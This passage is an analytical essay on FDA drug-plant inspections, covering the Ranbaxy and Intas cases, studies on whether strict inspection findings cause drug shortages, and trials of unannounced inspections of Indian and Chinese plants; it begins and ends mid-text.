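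Woodcock has a point that the alternative to a doubtful drug may be no drug, or one from a plant that nobody has inspected. For a cancer patient, a medicine with a small chance of contamination can easily be better than none. But this argument depends on how likely the drug is to be bad, and FDA had little independent evidence about that. Whether strict inspection results cause shortages is also in dispute, and Gies Business (2025) describes a study that found the opposite.

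The extra checks were a weak safeguard for the same reason. They relied largely on firms that FDA had banned partly because it couldn't trust their testing. At one Intas plant, inspectors wrote that staff had "routinely manipulated" records to hide particles in the drugs. FDA cited Sun's Halol plant in 2022 and 2025 for failing to investigate unexplained problems found in its drug testing. Using an independent laboratory would largely solve this problem, but FDA required one only in some cases, and neither FDA nor Intas would name the consultants who oversaw the work.

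FDA could have tested the drugs itself. Woodcock said testing was expensive and budgets were tight, but she conceded that regular tests would have increased FDA's confidence in the drugs. The European Union requires medicines made in India and China to undergo quality checks in the EU. Testing the exempted drugs would also have shown whether medicines from banned plants fail more often than others, which matters for the whole inspection system.

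FDA's secrecy about the import exemptions is harder to defend than the exemptions themselves. Since 2012 Congress has required FDA to report each year how it relaxes its rules to prevent shortages. FDA first mentioned the exemptions in 2024, in a footnote of a 25-page report. Woodcock said that publicity would have caused "some kind of frenzy". It might have, and some patients might have stopped taking medicines they needed, but doctors and hospitals could also have switched to another supplier where one existed. Two former FDA commissioners who knew of the practice told ProPublica they had not been part of the decisions. One of them, Margaret Hamburg, said the extent of the practice surprised her.

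In September 2025 Scott and Gillibrand asked FDA for a full list of the drugs exempted since 2020, each manufacturer's market share, and the definition of shortage FDA used. They wanted answers by mid-October.

### Ranbaxy: what inspectors found and what an insider knew

FDA imposed nearly its whole range of penalties on Ranbaxy Laboratories, once India's largest drugmaker. The case began in 2004, when Dinesh Thakur, a manager in the company's research division, examined the data behind its drug applications at his boss's request. He concluded that staff had invented test results for many products, which Ranbaxy sold in dozens of countries. His boss took the findings to members of the board. Both men later left the company, and in August 2005 Thakur wrote to FDA.

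FDA inspected Ranbaxy's plants at Paonta Sahib and Dewas in 2006 and found incomplete testing records and poor stability testing, the testing a firm does to show that a drug will last until its expiry date. It sent a warning letter about Paonta Sahib that June. In 2008 it inspected Dewas again and found the same kinds of problems. That September it sent the company two more warning letters and put both plants on import alert, which blocked more than 30 generic drugs. The import alert came three years after Thakur's first message and two years after the first warning letter, and the plants could keep exporting until then.

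In January 2012 Ranbaxy agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The decree kept drugs from the affected plants out of the US until the plants met FDA's standards, and required outside experts to audit the company's data. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Thakur received about $48 million of that under a law that rewards whistleblowers.

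In its plea, the company admitted selling adulterated batches and giving FDA false dates for stability tests. Staff should have run these tests months apart to show how the drugs aged, but they sometimes ran them on the same day or within a few days of each other.

Without the inspectors' evidence, FDA would have had only one former employee's word. But that evidence at first consisted of gaps in the records of two plants, which could have come from carelessness. Thakur could tell FDA that staff had invented results for many products and markets, and that senior people had known since 2004. A regulator should respond differently to fabrication than to carelessness. A careless firm may well repair its procedures after a warning letter, but there is little reason to trust a promise of repair from a firm that fabricates data.

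FDA might have reached the same conclusion without Thakur, given enough time. Ranbaxy's own consultants pointed out violations at both plants in 2003 and 2005, so competent outsiders with good access could see that something was wrong. Inspectors also sometimes catch falsification on their own, as they did at Intas. But Thakur told FDA where to look and how far the problem went, which an investigator who visits one plant for a week or two can rarely establish.

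The penalties didn't quickly change how the rest of Ranbaxy worked. FDA barred a third Indian plant, at Mohali, in September 2013, and a fourth, at Toansa, in January 2014. At Toansa, investigators found that staff had retested failed materials until they got a passing result. Sun Pharma, the owner of the Halol plant, completed its purchase of Ranbaxy in 2015.

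## Whether strict inspection findings cause drug shortages

A plant that stops production to fix problems inspectors found can't ship medicines in the meantime, and patients may go without. In 2012 a committee of the House of Representatives blamed overly strict enforcement for most American drug shortages. It claimed that FDA inspections had forced four leading generic drugmakers to shut 30% of their manufacturing capacity, according to AJMC's *House Report Blames Strict FDA for Drug Scarcity*. Robert Califf, a later FDA commissioner, accepted part of this argument, saying that inspections could worsen shortages if they led firms to shut production lines, according to Endpoints News' *Califf lays out drug shortage landscape*.

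The opposing argument is that poor quality causes both the bad finding and the shortage. A plant with glass fragments in its vials is likely to fail an inspection, and it may also have to stop production when it or a hospital notices the glass. Shortages would then tend to follow bad inspections even if inspections caused none of them.

Strict findings might also prevent shortages, because a plant that has to repair its equipment should have fewer breakdowns afterwards. A single finding could cause a three-month stoppage this year and prevent a longer one later. To measure the overall effect, a researcher needs to know what the plant would have done if inspectors had found nothing.

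### What FDA's own figures can't show

FDA attributed 62% of shortages from 2013 to 2017 to quality problems, according to Gies College of Business' *Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages* (2025). For drugs newly in shortage from 2022 to 2024, *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) lists the causes as quality issues or manufacturing delays (42%), increased demand (32%), trouble getting active ingredients (10%), natural disasters or health emergencies (4%), and discontinued products (4%). These add up to only 92%, which is too low for rounding to explain. The lower quality share in the later period doesn't show that manufacturing improved, because the categories differ and a surge in demand reduces every other cause's share.

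These figures describe what went wrong at the plant and don't show whether an inspection caused the shortage. For example, one plant might stop production because it finds glass in its own vials, and another because an inspector finds the glass. A third might make sound vials but close for months to rewrite procedures that an inspector criticised. FDA could reasonably attribute all three shortages to quality. The inspection clearly caused the third, but it caused the second only if the plant would otherwise have kept shipping. The 62% and 42% are therefore compatible with inspections causing many shortages or almost none.

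### GAO's study of injectable drugs

GAO's *Drug Shortages* (2016) tested whether enforcement was linked to shortages of 118 injectable drugs for infections and heart disease from 2012 to 2014. The shortage data came from the University of Utah Drug Information Service, which tracks supply problems for pharmacists. GAO used logistic regression to estimate how several factors changed the odds that a drug was in shortage in a given year.

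The model predicted an average shortage risk of 60.7%. The table below shows how much higher the risk would be if each factor applied to every drug.

| Factor | Increase in the risk of a shortage |
|---|---|
| Fewer suppliers than before | 16.8 percentage points |
| A generic version on sale | 12.3 points |
| A warning letter to at least one plant making the drug, in the previous two years | 8.1 points |
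| A fall in price | 0.7 points (not statistically significant) |

With the other factors held constant, a warning letter was associated with double the odds of a shortage. A drug with a 50% risk without a letter would have a 67% risk with one. The table's figure is smaller because the 60.7% average includes many drugs with a warning letter.

The association depends heavily on three large plants, as GAO acknowledges. The study has 354 observations (118 drugs over three years), but its evidence on warning letters comes from a handful of factories. In 2012, only one plant making these drugs received a warning letter, and that plant made 22 of the 118 drugs. GAO also lacked complete information on where about half of the drugs were made.

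A more serious problem is that GAO counted a drug as being in shortage in every year the shortage lasted, even if it had begun years earlier. Suppose a plant breaks down in 2010, its drug runs short, and FDA sends a warning letter in 2011. If the shortage lasts until 2012, the data show a letter followed by a shortage, although the shortage came first. Of the 73 drugs in shortage in 2014, 53 had been in shortage since an earlier year. When GAO looked only at the 20 shortages that began in 2014, none of its factors had a statistically significant effect. GAO reasonably attributes this to the small number of cases, but it leaves the study without clear evidence that shortages tend to start after warning letters.

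Drugs in shortage also came from more plants, a median of five compared with two for other drugs. If every plant had a 7% chance of a warning letter over two years, the chance that at least one of a drug's plants received one would be

two plants: 1 − 0.93² ≈ 14%

five plants: 1 − 0.93⁵ ≈ 30%

The actual shares in 2014 were 13% for drugs not in shortage and 47% for drugs in shortage. The number of plants alone could therefore produce roughly half the gap. The regression did not adjust for the number of plants. It did adjust for whether a drug had a generic version, which removes some of this distortion.

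FDA officials told GAO that a warning letter doesn't order a plant to stop production, and that the same faults at the plant could have caused both the letter and the shortage. The histories of seven large plants partly support the officials' account. All seven received warning letters and slowed or stopped production between fiscal 2010 and 2012, and FDA and others linked the plants to widespread shortages. One shutdown reportedly led to actual or potential shortages of more than 100 drugs.

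All seven plants had a history of problems. Six had particles in their injectable drugs, and FDA had already cited four of those six for the same violations at earlier inspections. FDA had inspected one of the seven six times since fiscal 2007 because of complaints or the plant's own reports of problems. Their problems did not come only from a suddenly stricter regulator. But GAO notes that nobody knows whether such plants would have shut down without a letter, and it agreed with the health department that the association between letters and shortages doesn't show that letters cause shortages.

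A later study of plants that make active ingredients, Socal's *Global production of APIs experiencing US drug shortages*, found no such association. Plants making ingredients in shortage did not differ from other plants in the year of their last FDA inspection or in whether they had received a warning letter. The plants making ingredients in shortage were very large, with some making over 100 ingredients, and a plant of that size will be connected to many shortages regardless of its quality.

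### Do shortages follow months with more citations?

Stomberg (2018), in *Drug Shortages, Pricing, and Regulatory Activity*, looked at shortages of both injectable drugs and non-injectable drugs such as tablets. The number of ongoing shortages rose in much the same way for both between 2001 and 2013, with a correlation of 0.94. Most explanations for the shortages concerned features of the injectables market, such as how Medicare pays for these drugs, but the similar rise was probably due to something common to both markets. Stricter FDA oversight was one candidate.

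He used the same Utah data to count how many shortages of each kind began every month, and compared them with FDA's activity in that month and up to six months earlier:

new shortages in month t = a + b₀X(t) + b₁X(t−1) + … + b₆X(t−6) + c × (1 if injectable, 0 if not)

X is the number of inspections that led to a citation for violating the manufacturing rules. Months with more of these inspections tended to be followed by months with more new shortages. The sum of the seven b weights implies that ten more of these inspections every month would go with about 1.4 more new shortages a month for each kind of drug, compared with an average of about five. Stomberg warns against relying on the individual weights, and the model explains only about 16% of the variation. The relationship was weaker when he counted all inspections, with or without a citation.

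Stomberg couldn't match the inspected plants to the drugs in shortage, because public data generally don't show which plant makes which drug. His results would look the same if the extra citations went to one group of plants and the shortages arose at another. The model also has no term for a general trend, so citations and shortages could seem related only because both rose during the period. A decline in quality across the industry, if there was one, would also have increased both.

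An instrumental variable might have separated these explanations, but Stomberg didn't find a usable one. He considered using events that change how FDA inspects for reasons unrelated to the plants, such as a change in FDA leadership, but his data covered too few of them.

### The study that found fewer shortages after bad results

*Obligatory Responses to FDA Inspection Outcomes and Future Drug Shortages* (Wang, Ball and colleagues, 2025) did use an instrumental variable and reached the opposite conclusion. Ball had earlier helped study whether FDA inspection results predict medical device recalls, and Anand, another co-author, had helped study how compliance decays between inspections.

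The researchers combined the Utah shortage data with 20 years of FDA inspection records obtained through a freedom-of-information request. Gies College of Business reports that plants with a VAI result were 77.2% less likely to have a shortage in the following 12 months, and plants with an OAI, the harsher result, were 96.4% less likely. Its account doesn't specify the comparison group, which was presumably plants with an NAI.

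Wang's explanation is that poorly run plants are more likely both to receive an OAI and to have shortages, which makes a simple comparison misleading. Once an inspection exposes a plant's problems, the plant usually improves its processes, and its production becomes more reliable.

The result depends on the instrument, which neither the paper's abstract nor the university's account names. The investigator's strictness would be a plausible choice, because Macher and colleagues found that it strongly affects a plant's rating, and plants don't choose who inspects them. But it would give misleading results if FDA sent its strictest investigators to plants with an unusual risk of shortages, or if those investigators affected supply other than through the rating.

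Wang and colleagues present their work as a check on GAO's, but the two findings could both be correct because they measure different things. GAO used a regression to test whether drugs were more often in shortage if one of their plants had received a warning letter. Wang and colleagues estimated how an OAI result affected later shortages, and many OAI results never lead to a letter.

### Are effects this large plausible?

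A 96.4% reduction would mean that an OAI prevents almost every shortage a plant would otherwise have had. If a plant's risk of a shortage in the next year were 20%, an OAI would cut it to 0.7% and a VAI to 4.6%.

FDA's figures on causes make a 96.4% reduction hard to believe. Quality problems cause 62% of shortages, or 42% by the more recent figure, so an OAI that prevented all of those shortages and no others would reduce the total by only that much. For a 96.4% reduction, better manufacturing would have to prevent nearly all the shortages at plants that received an OAI. That is possible if the plants were badly run, and a repaired plant may also cope better with a surge in demand. But it is a lot to expect within 12 months, when a plant should still be making repairs, since FDA's median time to resolve a warning letter is more than four years.

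Instrumental variables can also produce very large estimates by chance when the instrument barely changes the rating. Suppose strict and lenient investigators each inspect 1,000 similar plants, and the lenient ones give 100 OAI ratings while the strict ones give 120. Within a year, 200 plants in the lenient group and 196 in the strict group have a shortage. Dividing the 4 fewer shortages by the 20 extra ratings gives a reduction of 0.2 per OAI, enough to take a 20% risk down to zero. If the strict group had 204 shortages instead, the same calculation would imply that an OAI doubles the risk. Two groups of this size would often differ by four shortages by chance. A stronger instrument or more data would make the estimate steadier. Wang and colleagues report that other versions of their analysis gave consistent results, but the direction of their finding still deserves more confidence than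 its size.

Like other estimates of this kind, it applies only to borderline plants. These plants can probably fix their problems without closing, so the study provides little evidence about what happens after the worst inspections.

The estimate also reflects whatever FDA does to protect supply after a bad inspection result. By law, FDA must consider whether a warning letter could cause a shortage of a life-saving drug. It can give priority to competitors' applications, and it has exempted some drugs from import bans. An OAI might disrupt supply more without these precautions.

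Wang and colleagues conclude that FDA needn't hold back on OAI ratings for fear of shortages, and they describe the current OAI rate as exceedingly low. That description fits October 2008 to March 2013, when 4.8% of drug-quality inspections resulted in OAI ratings by Stomberg's count, but not fiscal 2025, when the share was 18%.

### Cisplatin: a shortage after an inspection

FDA inspected an Intas plant near Ahmedabad, India, from 22 November to 2 December 2022, according to its *Warning Letter 320-23-20* (2023). During this inspection, which Schulman and Kellermann date to 2023, an employee poured acid on quality records. Inspectors also found torn documents in bags under a stairwell, in a scrap room and in a truck, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Accord resumes making cancer drug cisplatin*.

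Intas then shut the plant, which had supplied more than half of the cisplatin in the US, according to MDedge. About two months after the inspection, FDA announced a shortage. The shortage spread to carboplatin (The Quint), another cancer drug made at the same plant, which doctors often use in place of cisplatin. Some hospitals had to ration the drugs.

Other manufacturers couldn't quickly fill the gap. Both drugs need special sterile production lines, and firms need FDA approval to expand or change those lines. Fresenius Kabi and Pfizer told KFF Health News that they had made more carboplatin since March 2023, but not enough to end the shortage (*Drugmakers Are Abandoning Cheap Generics*). Inventories were also small. One manufacturer told GAO that drugmakers typically hold two to three months of inventory, wholesalers about one month and hospitals a few weeks.

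In June 2023 FDA allowed imports of cisplatin made in China. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Balances Urgent Need For Platinum Chemotherapies* (2023) reports that FDA also let the Intas plant resume exporting both cancer drugs, but only batches that had passed an independent review. Production of cisplatin resumed about a year after the inspection.

Accounts differ on who stopped production. Becker's Hospital Review says FDA halted some of it, while MDedge calls the shutdown voluntary. FDA's later reaction suggests that the firm made the decision. Patrizia Cavazzoni, then head of FDA's drug division, criticised a firm for suspending operations after an inspection without contacting FDA first. She didn't name the firm, but Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Cavazzoni Criticizes Plant Shutdown That Triggered Serious Cisplatin Shortage* identifies it as Intas. She wanted manufacturers, especially major suppliers of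 essential medicines, to check with FDA before shutting down.

FDA sent its warning letter on 28 July 2023, months after the shortage began, so the letter can't have caused it. But if a shortage like this one lasted into the next calendar year, GAO's method would count it as a shortage that followed a warning letter.

The inspection probably did trigger the cisplatin shortage. A contaminated production line may force a plant to stop even without an inspection, but falsified records don't, so Intas could probably have kept shipping the drug if nobody had looked in the bags of destroyed quality records. Patients wouldn't necessarily have been better off, because without those records it was hard to know how good the drug was. The shortage was so severe partly because Intas stopped production without consulting FDA and because the US relied on that one plant for half its supply.

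The Intas case is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding. Their estimate is an average for borderline cases, and any competent investigator would have failed this plant. But the case shows why an average across plants is a poor guide to the risk for patients. If 99 small plants became more reliable after an OAI and one plant with half the market closed, the average would show a clear improvement even though thousands of patients went without treatment.

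FDA appears to have been more cautious about causing shortages at Intas's second plant. In May 2023, inspectors found that workers had made up favourable test results and ignored evidence of contamination. According to an unnamed source in a Bloomberg report republished by The Business Standard, Intas suggested pausing production for the US to address the problems, but FDA advised against it because it feared more shortages. If the account is correct, FDA avoided another immediate shortage by letting a plant with unreliable tests keep supplying Americans.

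### Low prices and unrewarded quality

Some economists trace both the poor quality and the shortages to the market for generic drugs. Pharmacies treat approved versions of a drug as interchangeable, and neither they nor patients can see which manufacturer maintains its equipment well. Buyers therefore choose mostly on price. If a firm spends more on quality and raises its price to cover the cost, it risks losing the contract to a firm that spends less.

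Prices can get very low. Stomberg gives the example of buspirone, an anxiety drug that sold for about 3 cents a tablet. In 2012, Medicaid's fee-for-service programme paid for around 85 million tablets, which earned all the manufacturers combined only about $2.5 million.

At such prices, a manufacturer may do better by accepting the risk of a shutdown than by preventing it. Suppose a drug earns its maker $500,000 in profit a year, and old equipment creates a 10% chance each year of losing all of that profit. The expected loss is $50,000 a year, so new equipment that cost $1 million and removed the risk would take 20 years to pay for itself. If the drug earned $5 million a year, the equipment would pay for itself in two years.

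Low prices also explain why a single closure can leave patients without a drug. The firms that spend least on quality can charge the least, so they may drive more careful competitors out of the market. When FDA or a breakdown stops production at the cheap supplier, there may be no other firm with the capacity to replace it. If the drug is old and earns only a tiny profit, the supplier has little reason to resume production quickly. KFF Health News quotes an industry estimate that generic drugmakers now lose money on about half of their products, up from about a third.

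The evidence for this argument is mixed. GAO found more shortages among drugs with generic versions, but no significant effect from a recent fall in price. Yurukoglu, an economist at Stanford, studied a change in how Medicare pays for drugs and found that shortages rose more for drugs whose payments fell more. That is better evidence than a comparison of cheap and expensive drugs, because the payment change came from government policy. But Stomberg points out that shortages rose similarly for non-injectable drugs, which the Medicare change didn't apply to, so the payment change can't be the whole explanation.

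FDA attributes drug shortages to the market. Twum, a regulatory specialist in its drug division, says the root cause is that the market doesn't reward manufacturers for mature quality systems. FDA proposes giving manufacturers a reason to invest in quality, partly by rating their plants.

Enforcement alone could raise quality, but Stomberg argues that it may cause shortages during the transition. Manufacturers decide how much to spend on quality partly based on how likely they think an inspection is. If FDA suddenly inspects more often or becomes stricter, it will catch manufacturers that had planned for laxer enforcement, and some will stop production. The shortages should fade as firms adjust. But if FDA relaxes the standard to keep drugs available, firms learn that its threats aren't credible and invest less the next time. FDA's import-ban exemptions carry this risk, particularly with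 firms that know they are hard to replace. Even if enforcement is consistent, Stomberg notes that firms will stay in the market at a higher standard only if they expect prices to rise enough to cover the cost.

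## Overseas plants and advance notice of inspections

American drug plants generally don't know when FDA is coming. According to RAPS, a GAO official told Congress that foreign plants may get up to 12 weeks' notice, which gives them time to correct problems before the inspection. More than half of the plants that supply the US are abroad. If notice lets them hide bad practices, FDA sees better conditions than usual in many of its inspections.

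Overall, FDA inspects foreign plants at least as often as domestic ones. The table below uses GAO's counts of inspections in fiscal 2023 and of plants in January 2024.

| Country | Inspections | Plants | Inspections per 100 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 212 | 592 | 36 |
| US | 444 | 1,980 | 22 |
| China | 90 | 487 | 18 |
| Germany | 20 | 195 | 10 |

FDA made more visits per plant in India than in the United States, perhaps because Indian firms apply to sell many generics and an application can lead to a preapproval inspection. So if Indian drugs are worse, less frequent FDA inspection is not the reason.

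Germany's figure is low partly because FDA trusts the German authorities and, since 2017, has been able to use their inspection reports in place of its own visits. In March 2020 FDA also began recognising inspections that European regulators carry out elsewhere, including in India and China. It uses reports from many other countries' regulators only alongside other information about the plant.

### Plants of the same company in Puerto Rico and on the mainland

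Roth, Gray and Leiblein (2011) compared 30 pairs of drug plants. Each pair had one plant on the US mainland and one in Puerto Rico, both owned by the same company and in the same industrial classification. This pairing keeps differences between careful and careless companies from distorting the comparison between locations.

On average, the Puerto Rican plants had a significantly higher quality risk, even after the researchers controlled for distance and for the general and industry-specific skills of the local population. They concluded that the most plausible remaining explanation was the difficulty of transferring and maintaining the knowledge needed to run a plant well. In Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants*, Gray attributed this to cultural differences, mainly language. He also said that these were established plants owned and managed by large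 American multinationals. A company that buys from an unrelated contract manufacturer might have even more trouble, though the study can't show that.

Roth and colleagues want FDA to inspect foreign plants more intensively. But Puerto Rico is American territory and its plants come under the domestic inspection programme, so differences in the inspection rules can't explain why they did worse. The study is better evidence that distance from head office, cultural if not geographic, can harm quality even under the same regulator. The researchers also reached their explanation by ruling out other causes, and they could rule out only those they had measured.

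### Indian and American versions of the same generic

To compare drugs instead of plants, a researcher needs to know which factory made each drug. FDA has this information but treats it as confidential. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) found another source, a public database of drug labels, many of which include the plant's identification number.

They linked each plant to its drugs and used each drug's FDA approval number to find its adverse event reports. They then matched drugs with the same active ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, as co-author Ball explains in his *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging* (2025). For example, they compared an Indian tablet of a blood-pressure drug only with tablets of the same drug from richer countries.

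The study covered 1,284 generics from emerging economies, 93% of them from India, and 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. It counted only unexpected events with serious outcomes, such as hospitalisation, disability or death. "Unexpected" presumably means that the drug's label didn't list the reaction, which would exclude most ordinary side effects.

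The Indian drugs had 54% more reports of these events than matched American ones, after adjustment for sales volume and other factors, according to the Kelley School of Business. This figure compares the two versions and doesn't measure how likely either is to harm a patient, so the risk from both could be very small.

Older generics accounted for the finding. Gray's explanation is that competition keeps lowering the price of older drugs, and the pressure to cut costs can then damage quality.

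### How much the adverse event reports can bear

Ball gives two reasons for relying on adverse event reports. First, the reports originate with people outside the firm, whereas firms have some discretion over whether to recall a drug. Second, flaws in the reports should be random, and random flaws would tend to hide a real difference between countries rather than create one.

He is right about random flaws. If doctors sometimes name the wrong manufacturer, some reports about Indian drugs are counted under American ones and vice versa, which shrinks the gap between them. Flaws that affect one group more than the other are a bigger worry. Many reports reach the FDA through the manufacturer, so a firm that records complaints carefully will look worse than one that loses them. News about dirty Indian factories may also make doctors quicker to suspect an Indian pill.

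The estimate also depends on the adjustment for sales. Suppose FDA receives 100 reports about an American version that sold 10 million tablets and 308 about an Indian version that sold 20 million. The rates are 10 and 15.4 per million, a gap of 54%. If the Indian version had really sold 30 million tablets, its rate would be 10.3 and the gap would be about 3%. Sales data for hundreds of drugs are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction, but a smaller error would still change the estimate.

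Ball also argues that matched drugs have equivalent designs, so manufacturing is the most reasonable explanation for any difference. This is a little too strong, because two generic tablets can share an active ingredient and still differ in their other ingredients or in how they release the drug. Teva's version of bupropion, which FDA eventually found was not equivalent to the brand, would have matched other bupropion tablets in a study like this. The comparison could also understate the harm from overseas manufacturing if poor ingredients cause some of it, because a factory in the US may buy its active ingredient from India or China.

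Even with these doubts, 54% is a large difference across many drugs. It is the best evidence so far that older Indian generics cause American patients more trouble, but much weaker evidence about why they do.

### Does inspection explain the gap?

Noh and colleagues did not isolate inspection as the cause. Indian and American plants differ in wages, suppliers, training and owners as well as in how much notice of inspections they get. Gray thinks regulatory oversight is the problem and points to advance notice, but he also says there are good manufacturers in India and bad ones in the US.

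The finding about older drugs suggests that advance notice isn't the whole explanation. A plant gets the same notice whether it makes old generics or new ones, so if notice alone were to blame, the newer Indian drugs should also have had more adverse events. Low prices fit the pattern better. The two could work together, since low prices give a firm a reason to cut corners and notice helps it avoid getting caught.

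According to Ball, the same group found in a working paper that Indian plants with preannounced inspections have significantly more serious adverse events than similar American plants with unannounced ones. But the two groups of plants differ in both country and notice, so the comparison has the same weakness as the first study. Comparing adverse events between Indian plants that get notice and Indian plants that don't would be more informative.

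### What a plant can do with eight weeks' notice

The FDA has practical reasons for announcing foreign inspections in advance. In *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025), Sweeney lists travel and access to the plant, visas, staff safety, translators and the high cost of trips. Notice also makes it more likely that the right people and records will be available.

The drawback of advance notice is that the plant can prepare. At the 2023 pace of about one visit every four and a half years, eight weeks is only about 3% of the time between visits. In principle, a plant could follow the rules for those weeks alone and look fine at every inspection.

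That would be hard in practice, because investigators also read records from the months before. Eight weeks is enough time to scrub the floors but not to produce a year of genuine test results, so workers would have to forge the results or destroy the bad ones. A surprise visit should therefore help most in finding dirty rooms, neglected procedures and discarded documents. It should help less in finding a badly designed process, such as the one that contaminated valsartan, because the process runs the same way every day.

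Investigators abroad have also generally relied on interpreters supplied by the plant. GAO reported in 2022 that FDA can't check how competent these interpreters are or whether they translate everything. A surprise visit is less useful if the investigator has to question workers through their employer's interpreter. FDA has planned a trial in China of between 34 and 119 inspections to test whether independent interpreters make a difference. According to GAO, FDA said in July 2025 that it couldn't start the trial until it had the resources.

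### The Indian trial of 2014–15

The FDA first tried short notice in India more than a decade ago. Altaf Lal became head of its India office in mid-2013, the year Ranbaxy pleaded guilty, and proposed making all Indian inspections unannounced or short-notice. He wanted to deal with fraud by companies and with compromised investigators. *You'll never look at a pill bottle the same way again* (Chemjobber, 2019), a blog post, quotes this account from a book by the journalist Katherine Eban.

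From January 2014 to August 2015, FDA gave Indian plants at most one business day's notice of inspections, according to GAO. FDA and State Department staff in India arranged the inspectors' visas and hotels, so the plants no longer had to help.

Eban describes the results as "instantaneous". In one early case, two investigators planned to arrive unannounced on a Monday but went a day early because they feared that word had got out. A plant can know about an officially unannounced visit in advance, especially when many people help to arrange it.

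FDA doesn't appear to have published an analysis of the trial's results. When it ended the trial, it told GAO that it had lacked a sufficient protocol and criteria for judging success, and that it needed to analyse the data. It did continue to make travel arrangements without involving the plants and to have colleagues brief investigators before each visit.

The lack of a protocol was a flaw. If every Indian plant gets short notice at the same time, the results can only be compared with earlier years or other countries, and a rise in bad results could come from stricter investigators or a different choice of plants. This justified improving the trial, but it didn't justify going back to long notice while FDA worked out what it had learned. The next trial started almost seven years after this one ended.

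### The trial that began in 2022

Congress told FDA to try again and set aside $3.5 million from the 2021 budget. The agency planned a controlled comparison based on a statistical model, according to Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue*, and began it in India in March 2022.

In this trial, "unannounced" means at most 72 hours' notice, sometimes less than an hour, and "preannounced" means at least eight weeks. According to GAO and Sweeney, FDA plans about 250 inspections of each kind across India and China, in three phases, and will compare their costs and the number and type of violations.

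How big a difference could the trial detect? For shares such as the percentage of inspections that end in OAI, the number of visits each group needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. If 10% of the preannounced visits end in OAI, 250 visits in each group would be enough to detect a rise to about 19%. A rise to 13% or 14% could easily look like chance, although it would matter to patients.

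The trial has moved slowly. By May 2024 FDA had begun 114 inspections in India and 28 in China. Of these, 110 were unannounced and 32 preannounced. At a 10% OAI rate, 32 preannounced visits would produce about three OAI results, too few for a useful comparison with the unannounced visits. GAO attributes the delays in China to travel restrictions, a new visa process and new laws on espionage and national security.

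FDA also sends two investigators on each unannounced visit, for safety, whereas one person used to carry out most foreign inspections alone. Two people can check more records and rooms, so if the preannounced visits in the trial have only one investigator, any extra violations found on unannounced visits could be due to the second investigator rather than the surprise. FDA would need to staff both kinds of visit the same way or adjust for the difference.

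### Results so far

FDA had still not published a comparison of the two kinds of inspection when Sweeney gave her update in October 2025. She said the trial was about 61% complete and the evaluation was in progress.

An internal FDA evaluation in April 2023 covered the first phase of the trial in India. The findings GAO describes all concern logistics. At two plants, investigators found another country's regulator already there, which caused no trouble. A third plant had gone out of business, and a fourth, which was on import alert, told investigators it wasn't ready. FDA sent both teams to a different plant the next day, and concluded that it didn't need to redesign the trial. The failed visits delayed the teams by a day rather than wasting the whole journey, which answers one of the old objections to surprise visits.

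Ball and other outside researchers estimated the effect of notice in a working paper by comparing surprise visits to Indian plants during the trial with earlier, preannounced visits to the same plants. Ball told the Senate that the odds of an OAI were nearly 250% higher when the visit was unannounced.

A 250% increase means that the odds were 3.5 times as high, but the share of visits ending in OAI rises by a smaller factor. If 10% of preannounced visits end in OAI, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 3.5 gives odds of 0.39, or a share of 28%, which would still be a very large effect.

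Comparing each plant with itself deals well with differences between plants, but several other things changed between the visits. The pandemic paused inspections in between, so many plants had gone years without one and may have become worse. The surprise visits also had two investigators.

The way FDA chooses plants can also bias the comparison. It usually takes a plant off the routine list after a failed inspection, so a plant that gets a routine surprise visit has probably passed its previous inspection. Suppose every plant has a 10% chance of failing any inspection, with or without notice. Among plants that passed last time, the share with an OAI would rise from zero to 10% even though notice made no difference. The bias is smaller if the researchers used several earlier inspections of each plant, and FDA's rule has exceptions, such as the plant on import alert. But Ball didn't mention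 an adjustment for this bias in his testimony, and the paper had not been peer reviewed when he described it.

The direction of the effect is believable, since it would be odd if eight weeks of preparation made no difference, but the size is doubtful. Even a correct estimate would show only that surprise visits find more violations. The trial's published design would show whether plants then make better drugs only if FDA tracks the quality of the drugs as well as the inspection results. According to GAO, FDA said in 2021 that it meant to assess the effect on public health.

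### An expansion ahead of the evidence

In May 2025 FDA announced it would make more unannounced visits to foreign plants, without waiting for the trial to finish. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, called the existing practice a "double standard". The agency also said it would clarify its policies so that investigators refuse lodging and transport from the firms they inspect.

Miller and Zeta's figures for FDA's offices in India and China show how quickly the change happened. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

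| Office and fiscal year | Inspections | Unannounced | With notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | about 74 |
| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 87% | about 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | about 156 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 61% | about 44 |

These figures may include products other than drugs, and US-based investigators also carry out many foreign inspections. But if the pattern is similar for drug plants, the trial will have trouble finding enough preannounced visits in India. It needs about 250 across the two countries and had only 32 by May 2024.

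The few plants that still get notice may also be unusual. FDA might notify them because they are remote, or because it needs a particular process to be running during the inspection. Comparing them with plants inspected without notice would then bring back the selection problem that the trial was meant to avoid.

Deterrence could also make advance notice seem not to matter. If managers in India now expect surprise inspections and keep their plants in order all year, announced and unannounced inspections will produce similar results.

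FDA had a reasonable case for going ahead anyway. American plants already received surprise visits, and after three years the trial was not close to an answer. FDA could still recover some of the lost evidence, because surprise visits became common in India earlier than in China. Researchers could test samples of drugs from both countries over several years and see whether Indian drugs improved first.

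### Have Indian plants improved?

The case for the Indian industry rests on inspection results. Vision IAS's *India's drugmakers show fewer side effects under harsher USFDA scrutiny* (2026), a summary of an Indian press report, says the OAI share for Indian plants fell between 2015 and 2025 while the global share rose. Despite the headline, its figures cover inspections, not patients. The table lists these figures beside other published ones.

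| Year | Place | Share ending in OAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | India | 12% | Vision IAS |
| 2015 | All countries | 9% | Vision IAS |
| 2017 | India | 8% | Citeline |
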